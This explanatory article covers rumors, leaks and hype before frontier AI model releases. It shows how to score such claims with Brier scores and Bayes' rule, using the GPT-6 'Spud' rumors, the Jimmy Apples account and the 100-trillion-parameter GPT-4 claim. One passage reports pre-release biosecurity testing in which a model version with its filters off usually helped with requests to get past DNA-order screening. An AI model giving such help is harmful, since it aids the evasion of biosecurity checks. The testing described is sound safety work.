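# Rumors, leaks and hype before frontier AI model releases, and how accurate they were

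## What happens before a new AI model is released

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT), Anthropic, Google and a few others build such models, and each model takes many months to get from first training to public release. During those months, the public hears about it through rumors, leaked details, teasing remarks from executives and odds on betting sites. Some of these claims turn out to be right and some badly wrong, and people outside the company can't check many of them even after the launch.

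### Size, compute and scores

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its parameters are the numbers inside the function that training adjusts, and people often use their count as a measure of the model's size. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion. (A popular rumor gave its successor, GPT-4, 100 trillion.)

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

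The N in that formula can be ambiguous because many large models now use a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the parameters for each token, or piece of text. These models have a total size and a much smaller active size. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. If someone reports only one of these numbers without saying which size it is, readers could misjudge the other by a factor of about eighteen, even though the reported number is correct.

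A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The score also depends on the harness, the software that feeds the tasks to the model and stores its notes between steps. For example, ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can find its way through unfamiliar environments. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it with OpenAI's own harness and 62.7% with the default one. A prediction of "above 90%" would therefore have been correct only with OpenAI's harness, and few rumors mention which harness is used.

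Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI describes the method in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is the safety document that a company publishes alongside a model. The developer uses reinforcement learning, rewarding attempts that succeed, and the model learns to write a long chain of intermediate text in which it tries different strategies and corrects its mistakes. The maximum length of this text is adjustable, so one model can have several scores on the same test. OpenAI's published figures for Astra are its highest scores at any setting.

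### From training to launch

Development starts with pre-training, in which the developer trains the model on enormous amounts of text for weeks or months. OpenAI said it trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do the arithmetic) at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. A project of that size is hard to hide because the research staff and the suppliers of chips, buildings and electricity all know that something large is under way, and companies that sell data may know too. Leaks at this stage can reveal a codename, the scale of the hardware, or the date a run began or ended, but how good the finished model will be is still mostly unknown.

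Further tuning, usually called post-training, comes next. The developer shows the model examples of good work, applies reinforcement learning and trains it to refuse dangerous requests. For Astra, OpenAI paid for or produced new material on a large scale. According to its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which EU law requires, it worked with experienced professionals to create data that imitates office work, and generated more with its older models GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. The latest data dates from 6 August 2026, four weeks before the launch. Staff can now compare the model with its predecessor, so test scores can leak, as can their excitement or disappointment. Outside contractors see only their own part of the work, but someone who spends a month writing spreadsheet exercises can guess what the company is aiming for.

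Many more people then get access to the model. OpenAI let its staff use Astra "weeks before launch", after the model had passed an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it stays within what people have authorized it to do) and a period of restricted use. Outside specialists test for particular dangers at about the same stage. The biosecurity group SecureBio records in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that it got access to Astra's successor on 26 October 2026, delivered first findings on 30 October, received updated launch candidates on 6 November and submitted its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, about three weeks after SecureBio first got access.

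SecureBio's findings also show how an accurate leak can mislead. In one test, SecureBio asks models for help getting past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, the October version refused only 2.1% of these requests, while earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. With the production filters on, the model refused throughout. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. A leak of the October figure would have been accurate, but only for a configuration that no customer ever received. Scores on a virology test stayed at about 59% to 62% across the versions, as expected, since SecureBio was testing the same underlying model with different safeguards. At this late stage, a leaked capability score probably stays accurate longer than a leaked description of behavior.

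Safety tests can also stop a release. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but scrapped it because the model fell short of the company's safety and alignment standards in internal testing (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Any rumors of an October launch may well have been accurate about OpenAI's plan at the time.

Selected customers try the model next, or at the same time. When OpenAI launched Astra, it published praise from the software company Cognition, the legal AI firm Harvey and the trading firm Jane Street, which had all already run their own tests. Cloud partners also prepare before the release. OpenAI announced that Microsoft and Amazon would offer Astra through their own services, which requires listings and technical work in advance. Traces of an unreleased model tend to appear at this stage, in a website, a software file, a usage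 log or an anonymous public test. Journalists and reviewers often come last, with a briefing or early access under embargo, a promise to publish nothing before an agreed time.

Even reviewers with real access may not have tried the final product. Early testers of GPT-6.2 Astra complained that the model got stuck in unproductive loops and abandoned tasks too soon. OpenAI replied that some of them had missed last-minute improvements, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*. This explanation is convenient for OpenAI, but it is plausible given how late SecureBio received new versions.

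A launch can take days. On 3 September OpenAI opened Astra to a limited set of organizations and promised it to paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days". The outcome of a bet on the release date could depend on which of these events counts as the release.

### Rumor, leak, official hint and hype

A rumor is a claim about an unreleased model that circulates without a source the public can check. A leak is non-public information disclosed without the company's approval, whether deliberately or by accident. An official hint is a public statement or teaser about an unreleased model from the company or its staff. Hype is expectations that exceed the available evidence, and it can arise from any of the other three.

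Whether a statement counts as an official hint or a leak depends on how it became public. In late 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, foreshadowed a new ChatGPT model in an internal "code red" message, which the press then described, for instance in the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI launches new ChatGPT model focused on providing ‘professional’ assistance*. This was a leak because the message was meant for staff, unless the company also wanted the press to have it, in which case it was closer to the official hint Altman could have given on stage. Outsiders can rarely tell which it was.

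In practice, leaks, official hints, rumors and hype get mixed together. The stories about GPT-6, supposedly codenamed "Spud", that circulated in 2026 are a typical example, and AutoKaam's *2M-Token GPT-6 Torches Anthropic's Lead* contains all four. It opens with a claim that would be a leak if true, that OpenAI finished pre-training the model in Abilene, Texas, on 24 March. For the date it cites other websites and "multiple AI research trackers", with no visible first-hand source. It then adds an official hint, Altman's remark that the launch was "a few weeks away". The same sentence mentions a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of 2 million tokens, so a hasty reader could attribute that number to Altman too, but it is a rumor that nothing on the page traces to OpenAI. The headline is hype about a model that no reader could yet try.

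BestHub's *What's Inside GPT‑6's 'Spud' Release* put the model's size at 5 to 6 trillion parameters and its price at $2.50 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. AutoKaam expected a launch in May or June, but OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, at $10 for input and $50 for output. The Free Press Journal reported a context window of 1,050,000 tokens.

Whether "Spud" was the model that OpenAI eventually sold as GPT-6 is a separate question. OpenAI could release a model under any name, whatever its codename, and it used the names GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 before GPT-6. One piece of evidence is the EU form, in which OpenAI states that Astra is not a modification of an earlier model and that the company collected web pages for the training data until about May 2026. This fits poorly with a pre-training run that ended in March but doesn't rule it out, since developers can also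 use web text in later stages of training.

### What a company reveals at launch

OpenAI's launch page for Astra, *GPT-6 Astra*, is typical of late 2026. It gives the model's name, price and rollout plan, along with long tables of scores. OpenAI chose the tests and the rival models. The only Google model is Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's line of lighter models, and most of its column is blank. Still, not every result favours Astra. The page introduces it as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", but further down lists its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests, as 61.2, compared with 65.7 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Scores can also change after publication. On 22 September OpenAI corrected Astra's results on a health benchmark in the system card because it had set up the original test wrongly.

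On the same page, OpenAI does not give Astra's parameter count or total training compute, or say whether the model is a mixture of experts. It describes its method only as "years of research and big bets". In the system card, OpenAI says in a single sentence that it trained the model on "diverse datasets" and filtered them. Nine months earlier, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2, had at least named the broad sources of data, such as the public internet, partners and users.

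The EU form makes up for some of this, though its size ranges are very wide. For text, OpenAI ticked the highest box available, "more than 10 trillion tokens", and named one large public dataset, the web archive Common Crawl. That answer would refute a rumor of 8 trillion tokens but can't distinguish 20 trillion from 200 trillion.

The chip count doesn't help much either. If each of 100,000 GPUs managed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and training lasted ninety days (both figures are illustrative assumptions), the total would be about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Dividing by six times 10 trillion tokens, as in the formula above, gives at most about 5 trillion active parameters. This ceiling would be higher with faster chips or a longer run and lower with more training text, and the total size of a mixture of experts could be many times larger than its active size. The calculation therefore can't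 rule out BestHub's 5 to 6 trillion, or almost any other number.

Other companies are secretive about the same things. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers out of 100 on how much they disclose, and found that training data and training compute were among the most opaque topics. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of that drop may be due to changes in the questions and the companies scored, but some developers clearly disclosed less than before. AI21 Labs, one of the more open developers, disclosed its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10²³ operations) but withheld it in 2025.

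Whether a claim can be resolved, meaning settled as true or false by a rule fixed in advance, depends largely on what kind of claim it is. Claims about names, prices, context windows and dates are usually resolved within days of a launch. Benchmark claims can be resolved if whoever made them specified the version and the harness. Claims about size or method may never be resolved unless the company later discloses the details or someone leaks a document, so a person who invents a parameter count is fairly unlikely to be proven wrong.

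Below are five claims that reached the public before a launch, with the OpenAI model that followed each.

| When the claim circulated | Claim | Model that followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 to early 2023 | GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters | GPT-4, 14 March 2023 |
| November 2023 | OpenAI had made a secret research breakthrough called Q* | o1, 12 September 2024 (preview) |
| 2024 to mid-2025 | GPT-5 would be a large step up from GPT-4 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 |
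| December 2025 | A new ChatGPT model was close, according to Altman's "code red" message | GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 |
| Autumn 2026 | OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after safety tests | GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November 2026 |

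## Writing down a rumor so that it can be scored

A single story about an unreleased model often mixes claims that outsiders can check with claims they can't. To find out how reliable such stories are, a reader has to separate the claims and write down what would make each one true. This needs to happen before the launch, because people remember their good guesses better than their bad ones, and wrong posts tend to disappear.

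### What to write down

The record starts with the rumor's exact words, its date and its first source. If the source is an article, the words should come from the body, because the headline can overstate the claim. The Columbia Journalism Review, using a database of rumors called Emergent, found that many news organizations stated a claim as fact in the headline but treated it as unverified in the article. A saved copy is safer than a link, which stops working if the author deletes the post.

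Finding a rumor's first source takes some searching. In *Rumor Has It*, Ahern and Sosyura studied newspaper rumors about company mergers from 2000 to 2011. They followed each article's citations back to one that cited no other outlet, then searched the week before it for earlier reports. They traced 2,142 articles to 501 rumors, about four articles per rumor.

Next, the reader splits the story into separate claims, which may cover the model's existence, name, release date, price, size, training method, capability and significance. Each claim needs its own scoring rule, with a deadline, a source that decides the outcome and, for numbers, a margin of error. For a claim that the model is "a big step up", the rule also has to specify the earlier model it is compared with.

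The "Spud" stories about GPT-6 show what such a sheet looks like. The rules below come from hindsight, which a real sheet must avoid.

| Kind of claim | Claim | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence and name | OpenAI will release a model called GPT-6 | Public release by the end of 2026 | True |
| Date | It will come out in May or June | First customers have access by 30 June | False (3 September) |
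| Price | $2.50 per million input tokens, $12 for output | Launch prices, within 10% | False ($10 and $50) |
| Capability | Context window of 2 million tokens | Size at launch, within 10% | False (1,050,000) |
| Size | 5 to 6 trillion parameters | OpenAI discloses the count within a month of launch | Cannot be settled |
| Method | Pre-training ended in Abilene on 24 March | OpenAI confirms it within a month of launch | Cannot be settled |
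| Significance | GPT-6 will end Anthropic's lead | Higher score than Anthropic's best model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | False (61.2 against at least 65.7) |

Someone could have made the one true claim without inside information, because OpenAI had been numbering its models upwards for years. The score for the significance claim depends most on the choice of rule, and a different rule might have reversed it.

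The possible outcomes must include "cannot be settled" from the start. Otherwise, a believer can treat a rumored parameter count as not yet disproved while a skeptic treats it as wrong. Unsettled claims stay out of the accuracy score, but readers should still count them, because a leaker whose claims mostly can't be settled has given the public very little useful information.

Claims about dates need careful wording. For the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, "OpenAI plans an October launch" was true, but "GPT-6.1 Astra will launch in October" was false. Ahern and Sosyura faced the same problem with merger rumors, because real talks can collapse. They counted a rumor as accurate only if the company received a public takeover bid within a year. They also checked that the features associated with accuracy were unrelated to how often talks failed. This rule penalizes reporters who correctly described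 talks that later broke down, but outsiders can apply it.

### Scoring a probability

Each claim then gets a probability. It can be the reader's own estimate or, with some care, the price on a betting market. After the claim resolves, the Brier score measures how far off the probability was:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability and o is the outcome, 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it didn't. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the measure in 1950 for weather forecasts. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

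Suppose that in April 2026 a reader gave a 95% chance that a model called GPT-6 would come out that year, 60% that it would launch in May or June, and 30% that it would have the rumored price. If only the first prediction came true, the scores would be 0.0025, 0.36 and 0.09, which average about 0.15. A more skeptical reader who gave 95%, 20% and 5% would have averaged 0.015.

Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is q, a forecaster who states p has an expected score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster has no control over q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is smallest when p equals q, so overstating or understating confidence worsens the expected score.

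Average scores are comparable only when people answer the same questions, because anyone can improve an average by adding easy ones, such as whether OpenAI will release any model next year.

### How often rumors come true elsewhere

A sensible first probability starts from the base rate, how often similar claims come true. Takeover rumors are a useful comparison because a bid, like a launch, either happens in public by a certain date or doesn't. Of the 501 rumors Ahern and Sosyura studied, 167, or one in three, led to a public bid within a year. Giving every rumor a 90% chance would have produced a Brier score of 0.54, and giving each one 33% would have lowered it to 0.22.

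Pound and Zeckhauser (1990), in *Clearly Heard on the Street*, found a somewhat higher rate. They studied 42 takeover rumors from a Wall Street Journal column between 1983 and 1985, and 18 of the companies (43%) received a bid within a year. Their selection was stricter because the rumor had to be the column's main subject and analysts had to broadly agree that a bid was possible.

Reported accuracy is much higher for workplace rumors. Rochester Institute of Technology's *The Truth about Rumors and Why We Believe Them* describes a book by the psychologists Nicholas DiFonzo and Prashant Bordia, who found that most workplace rumors are "95 percent accurate". They surveyed employees and interviewed public relations professionals about rumors from their own experience. People may more easily recall rumors that came true, which would raise the figure. The phrase could also mean that a typical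 rumor had 95% of its details right, rather than that 95% of rumors were true.

*Corporate rumor activity, belief and accuracy* (DiFonzo and Bordia, 2002), an earlier survey, also relied on memory. Its respondents, senior communications executives at Fortune 500 companies and heads of public relations firms, described rumor episodes they had been through. Rumors that people discussed more tended to become more accurate.

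Still, some of the gap in accuracy between workplace and takeover rumors is probably real. According to DiFonzo's encyclopedia entry *Rumors*, rumors in an established office grapevine tend to be accurate, while those that follow natural disasters tend to be wrong. Being able to check a rumor helps a lot. In a Second World War field study, rumors among soldiers who could ask their officers whether a rumor was false were highly accurate. In a laboratory study, rumors passed along a chain of people stayed more accurate when each pair could discuss them.

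Bordia and DiFonzo argue in *Rumors during organizational change* that people who want the facts produce more accurate rumors than people who want to please a listener or feel better about themselves. For example, an employee who may lose their job has a strong reason to find out the truth.

Public rumors about AI models have few of these advantages. Readers can't ask the company's managers, and someone who posts a rumor can gain followers whether or not it is right. Ahern and Sosyura found that rumors about large, well-known companies were less likely to come true, probably because newspapers will print a weaker story if more people want to read it. About 15% of the companies in the rumors they studied owned one of the world's most valuable brands, compared with 1% of the companies in actual mergers. One in three is therefore a more reasonable starting point than 95% for an unsourced claim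 about OpenAI with a definite deadline, though that figure comes from another industry.

Ahern and Sosyura also looked for features that could predict a rumor's accuracy better than the base rate. Reporters who were older, had studied journalism or specialized in the company's industry were more accurate. A newspaper's age, circulation, location and type of ownership made no significant difference, so it makes sense to keep a separate record for each reporter. Accurate articles more often named a takeover price or possible bidders, or described the talks as advanced. Articles with words such as "maybe", "appears" and "conceivable" were less likely to be accurate.

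This last finding seems to conflict with Bordia and DiFonzo's work, in which people looking for the facts are the ones who add "this may or may not be true". The results may differ because the speakers are hedging different things. A colleague who says "I heard this from someone on the team, but I'm not sure" is describing the evidence, while a newspaper that writes "a bid is conceivable" may have almost no evidence to describe.

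Precise details online deserve some suspicion, because an anonymous website that publishes a wrong price has much less reputation to lose than a newspaper reporter. The exact "Spud" prices were easy to check, but their precision was no reason to believe them, and they were wrong by a factor of about four.

### How far a new signal should move the estimate

When a new signal arrives, Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is simplest with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

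new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more often the signal appears when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 20% chance of being released within two weeks, or odds of 1 to 4. Then its name appears in a public software file, and such traces are four times as common before a release as at other times. Multiplying the odds by 4 gives 4 to 4, which is a 50% chance.

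Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 100 such two-week periods, 20 end in a release. If the trace appears in 40% of those 20 and 10% of the other 80, it appears in 8 periods of each kind. For someone who sees the trace, the chance of a release is therefore 50%.

The calculation depends on how often the signal appears when no launch follows, which people rarely record. If a trace appears before every launch but also in half of all other weeks, the likelihood ratio is only 2, and seeing the trace raises a 20% chance of a launch to 33%.

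### Why leakers look better than they are

Vague wording makes a prediction hard to get wrong. A post saying "Something big is coming from OpenAI" is about as likely before a minor launch as before a major one, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it should barely change anyone's estimate of which is coming. Between December 2025 and September 2026, OpenAI went from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 with several releases in between, so followers could have matched almost any such post to a release.

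When many people guess a launch date, some will probably be right by luck. Suppose a model will launch within the next 30 days and 100 accounts each pick a day at random. On average, about three will be right, and the chance that at least one will be right is 97%. After the launch, people share the correct posts and ignore the others. One person can get the same effect by posting many dates and deleting the wrong ones.

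Starting with an event and looking back for rumors has the same flaw. Pound and Zeckhauser pointed out that earlier researchers had started with companies that received takeover bids and then searched for rumors about them, which left out every false rumor. Their own study started with the rumors. A list of "leaks that came true" compiled after a launch also omits the false ones.

Copied reports can look like confirmation. In the example above, one report with a likelihood ratio of 4 raised the chance of a release from 20% to 50%. If two more websites repeat it and a reader treats each as independent evidence of equal strength, the odds rise to 4 to 1 and then 16 to 1, or 94%. But if both websites copied the first report, their likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate should stay at 50%.

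Investors seem to make this mistake with real money. According to Boston College's description of *Can social media distort price discovery?*, Shu and co-authors found that merger rumors with many tweets were no more likely to come true. But the more people retweeted a rumor, the more it distorted the share price, and the distortion lasted for weeks. Ahern and Sosyura found that the average company's shares rose on a rumor and then fell 1.4% over the next ten days, which suggests that investors had believed it too readily. Pound and Zeckhauser found no overreaction, but returns varied so widely across their 42 companies that they would probably have missed an effect of that size.

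Finally, a leaker who keeps moving the date, from May to June to "delayed until September", will eventually be right. Each new date is a new claim, and the earlier claim is still wrong if the model isn't released by its deadline. Pound and Zeckhauser's list of bid dates shows how much the deadline matters.

| Time allowed after the rumor | Companies that had received a bid, out of 42 | Share |
|---|---|---|
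| 50 days | 2 | 5% |
| 90 days | 7 | 17% |
| 180 days | 13 | 31% |
| One year | 18 | 43% |

The same rumors are 5% or 43% accurate, depending on how long they are given to come true. Pound and Zeckhauser took the low early figure as a sign that few of the rumors came from insiders who knew of an imminent deal. A leaker who knows a launch date should be accurate even when the deadline is short.

### The record of Jimmy Apples

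"Jimmy Apples" is an anonymous account on X (formerly Twitter) that hinted at inside knowledge of OpenAI. The Spectator's *Rishi Sunak is too late* (2023) collected its best-known claims. The original posts are hard to check because the owner deleted the account for a time in September 2023.

| Claim | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 will come out on 14 March 2023 | 4 March 2023 | True |
| OpenAI uses the codenames Gobi and Arrakis | By 1 November 2023 | Apparently true, but the dates of the posts are unclear |
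| GPT-5 finished training in October 2022 with 125 trillion parameters | By late September 2023, as others reported it | Cannot be settled |
| Artificial general intelligence will arrive by 2025 | April 2023 | False by Altman's account, if "by 2025" means before that year began |
| "AGI has been achieved internally" | 18 September 2023 | False by Altman's account, otherwise cannot be settled |

The GPT-4 date is the account's best result. It was exact and came ten days ahead, and the Spectator reports that other people had got the date wrong. The codenames are also impressive if the account posted them before the press reported them. The Information's *OpenAI Dropped Work on New ‘Arrakis’ AI Model in Rare Setback* supports the name Arrakis, and Fortune (2023) was covering the story by 18 October. But the Spectator doesn't report when Apples posted either name, and a codename posted after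 a press report is no evidence of inside access.

In *Jimmy Apples, source of the rumor that OpenAI has achieved AGI internally*, Jorterder (2023) called the account's owner "a credible insider" after an investigation. A commenter replied that the owner deleted posts every few months, leaving only other people's reports of them. The commenter thought that either this weak evidence or "a common trick used by sports fans" could explain the correct predictions, and listed the GPT-5 claim as one nobody should count as a success.

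A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the deletions matter. Suppose that one in a hundred such accounts belongs to a real insider, that an insider names the right day half the time, and that a guesser picks one day out of 30. A correct date then has a likelihood ratio of 15, which raises the chance that the owner is an insider from 1% to about 13%. If the owner had posted five different dates and deleted the four wrong ones, a guesser would have a one in six chance of including the right day. The likelihood ratio would fall to 3, and the chance that the owner is an insider would be only about 3%. There is no evidence that Apples did this with GPT-4, but the deletions make it impossible to rule out.

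Apples also posted a photograph of a receipt from a restaurant opposite OpenAI's headquarters. The receipt is consistent with Apples being an employee but doesn't establish it, since any customer could have had one.

There is no agreed test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means an AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a person can. Correct dates are also weak evidence that the claim about AGI was right, because even a real employee who knew the GPT-4 launch date might know nothing about the company's most advanced research.

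About a week after the post, Altman repeated the sentence on Reddit. The Independent's *ChatGPT boss says he’s created human-level AI, then says he’s ‘just memeing’* reported that he soon edited his comment to call it a joke. DailyAI quoted the rest of the edit: "when AGI is achieved it will not be announced with a Reddit comment". The joke spread the rumor much further, but it should hardly have changed anyone's estimate, because a chief executive with a secret is about as likely to make such a joke as one without.

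The Algorithmic Bridge's *AGI Has Been Achieved Internally* judged the claim untrue but added that outsiders couldn't really know, because AGI had no shared definition or test and OpenAI was secretive. Better evidence came in January 2025 when, amid similar rumors, Altman wrote that OpenAI was not about to deploy AGI, "nor have we built it", and told fans to cut their expectations "100x" (Fortune, 2025). If that was true, OpenAI had not built AGI in September 2023 either, at least by Altman's definition. He had an interest in what people believed about his company, but this is a direct denial, and nobody has produced comparable evidence that the rumor was true.

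Of Apples's five claims, one was clearly right, one was probably right, two conflict with what Altman has said, and one is impossible to settle. They can't give a meaningful success rate, because they are the posts that other people chose to remember, and nobody knows how many others the account's owner deleted.

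## Tracing the claim that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters

In the winter of 2022–23, millions of people saw a picture that showed GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) as a tiny circle and GPT-4 (100 trillion), which OpenAI had not yet released, as a huge one. Most people who posted it gave no source. The 100 trillion figure traces back, in a few steps, to the head of a chip company, who had said something noticeably different.

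### A remark from a company that sold very large computers

In August 2021, Will Knight wrote in Wired about Cerebras Systems, a start-up that makes each of its chips from a whole silicon wafer. His article, *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible*, quotes the company's chief executive, Andrew Feldman: "From talking to OpenAI, GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters." Feldman added that GPT-4 would not be ready "for several years".

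The remark was second-hand, and Feldman didn't name anyone at OpenAI or say whether they had described a firm plan or a distant hope. He had some access, since Cerebras had talked to OpenAI's engineers and Altman had invested in Cerebras. But he also had something to sell, because Cerebras was presenting technology that week for models of up to 120 trillion parameters, when the largest had about 1 trillion. Cerebras had tested it with "synthetic parameters" because, as Feldman acknowledged, nobody had built a model of that size. Mike Demler, an industry analyst, thought the technology made sense only for training the very largest models. Cerebras therefore needed customers who wanted such models, and a belief that OpenAI was planning one would have helped sales.

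Feldman's figure for GPT-4 was the same as the brain figure in his own sales pitch. That is a better reason to doubt it than his commercial interest, since a supplier with a commercial interest can still be right about a customer's plans. In its press release, Cerebras (2021) called the new machine "brain-scale". The human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and Cerebras treated one parameter as equivalent to one synapse. Someone at OpenAI may have mentioned a brain-sized model as a long-term ambition, which Feldman then attached to the next version number, but there is no public evidence of what anyone told him.

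The picture may be about a year older than Feldman's remark, if the podcaster Lex Fridman remembered correctly. In March 2023, he told Altman that it came from a talk he had given when GPT-3 was released in 2020. In The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*, Fridman says he was comparing language models with the brain's synapses and used the name GPT-4 for some later model, when he should have said "GPT-N". He says journalists then took a snapshot out of context.

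Fridman took his number from the count of synapses in the brain, and Feldman may have done the same. A synapse count is not evidence about OpenAI's plans, but someone who found both the talk and the Wired article might have counted them as two confirmations.

### A headline and a denial

Altman contradicted the figure within weeks. JoshuaFox (2021), in *Sam Altman at the AstralCodexTen Online Meetup*, announced a question-and-answer session with him for 5 September 2021. About 250 people attended. One of them posted notes but later took them down because Altman wanted the conversation to stay more or less off the record. The Decoder's *OpenAI* preserved the main points. Altman said that a model with 100 trillion parameters was a long way off and that OpenAI was not aiming for that size with GPT-4. He expected GPT-4 to be text-only and probably not much larger than GPT-3, though it would need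 much more computing power. Some attendees thought the notes misrepresented parts of what he said, so the details may be inaccurate.

Six days after the meetup, the technology writer Alberto Romero published *GPT-4 Will Have 100 Trillion Parameters* (2021) in Towards Data Science. The headline continued "500x the Size of GPT-3". Romero quoted Feldman correctly in the article, but his headline omitted the word "about", the source of the figure and the expected wait of several years. Outside the quotation, he also changed "several years" to "a few years".

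Romero later examined these changes in *GPT-4*, an essay in his newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, and accepted part of the blame for the rumor. He had been unable to check Feldman's claim and had taken it at face value, and the article felt like a scoop to him at the time. About 100,000 people read the article, most of whom found it through Google. Romero also remembered Altman's denial as coming soon after his article, but it came before. He may have heard about the denial later.

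In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Rumor*, daveshapautomator announced that GPT-4 would be "500x larger, available in a few years". Both phrases match Romero's article and neither is in Feldman's quote, which suggests that the poster had read the article. Other users soon replied that Altman had contradicted the claim, but his denial was harder to find than the rumor because he had asked for the notes recording it to be taken down. One user could not find the link, and another reported that the site with the notes was having problems. The original poster then accepted that Feldman might have misunderstood or speculated.

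His request for discretion also delayed the correction. Romero waited seven months before publishing *GPT-4 Is Coming Soon. Here's What We Know About It* in April 2022, which said that GPT-4 would not have 100 trillion parameters. It described the earlier figure as something he had "hypothesized", a much weaker word than "will". The new article eventually got about 200,000 views, twice as many as the original, which he marked as out of date. In November, *GPT-4 Rumors From Silicon Valley* (Romero, 2022) cited several sources who expected the model between December and February, and it came out two weeks after that window. By Romero's own account, the piece also rejected the 100-trillion figure again.

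Copies of the 2021 article included none of this. On 1 November 2022, a personal blog reposted the article's opening under its original headline, without Romero's notice.

### Five million views

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that month. Fortune (2023) noted that its unexpected success greatly increased the hype about GPT-4. Two versions of the picture that Romero found on Twitter had 5 million views between them, about fifty times as many as his article. Similar pictures spread on LinkedIn and Reddit. Juan_Olano shared one on a forum for machine-learning students and gave only "LinkedIn post" as the source. According to the accompanying text, GPT-4 would be released within the next few months.

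The expected release date had moved closer, but the claimed parameter count was still 100 trillion. Feldman had been talking about a model several years away, and Romero later pointed out that nobody would call the year and a half between the Wired article and GPT-4's expected release "several years". Feldman might have meant a later model, even though he named GPT-4. People who saw only the picture couldn't have noticed the discrepancy.

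In January 2023, Connie Loizos of the newsletter StrictlyVC asked Altman about the picture. He called the 100-trillion claim "complete bullshit", Futurism reported. *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, a lightly edited version of parts of the interview, doesn't include that phrase, but in it Altman calls the rumor mill ridiculous and predicts that people's hopes for GPT-4 will be disappointed. Loizos doesn't mention a number in the transcript. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors* gave the rumored size as 10 trillion, a tenth of what the pictures claimed.

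| When | Who | Version of the claim | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Feldman | About 100 trillion, from talking to OpenAI, several years away | |
| September 2021 | Romero's headline | GPT-4 will have 100 trillion | No "about", no source, no date |
| After Romero's article | daveshapautomator | 500 times larger, in a few years | "Several years" became "a few years" |
| November 2022 | A blog's repost | Romero's original headline | No sign of his correction |
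| Winter 2022–23 | Viral pictures | 100 trillion next to 175 billion | No source, and a release within months |
| January 2023 | The Decoder | A rumor of 10 trillion | Ten times smaller |

Altman directly denied the claim, and he had rejected the same figure sixteen months earlier. But he had a reason to lower expectations, as Futurism pointed out, and he declined to give the real size. Readers could check whether a model of 100 trillion parameters was feasible without relying on his word.

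### Checking the number with arithmetic

A rule of thumb estimates the number of operations needed to train a model as six times its parameters times its training tokens. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and roughly 300 billion training tokens, that gives about 3.2 × 10²³ operations. The rumor gives only a parameter count, so applying the rule to it requires assuming an amount of training text and a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token.

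The lowest reasonable assumption is that OpenAI would train the giant model on no more text than GPT-3:

6 × (100 × 10¹²) × (300 × 10⁹) = 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations

A 100-trillion-parameter model would have had 571 times as many parameters as GPT-3. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The rumored model would have needed about nine times as many, which is not physically implausible. But it would have been a strange use of money, because the model would have had more than 300 parameters per training token.

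In spring 2022, the AI company DeepMind published results from a model called Chinchilla that made the rumor look much worse. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, and DeepMind trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. It outperformed much larger models that had seen less text, including GPT-3 and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG from Microsoft and Nvidia. At the same ratio, a model of 100 trillion parameters needs 2 quadrillion tokens:

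6 × (100 × 10¹²) × (2 × 10¹⁵) = 1.2 × 10³⁰ operations

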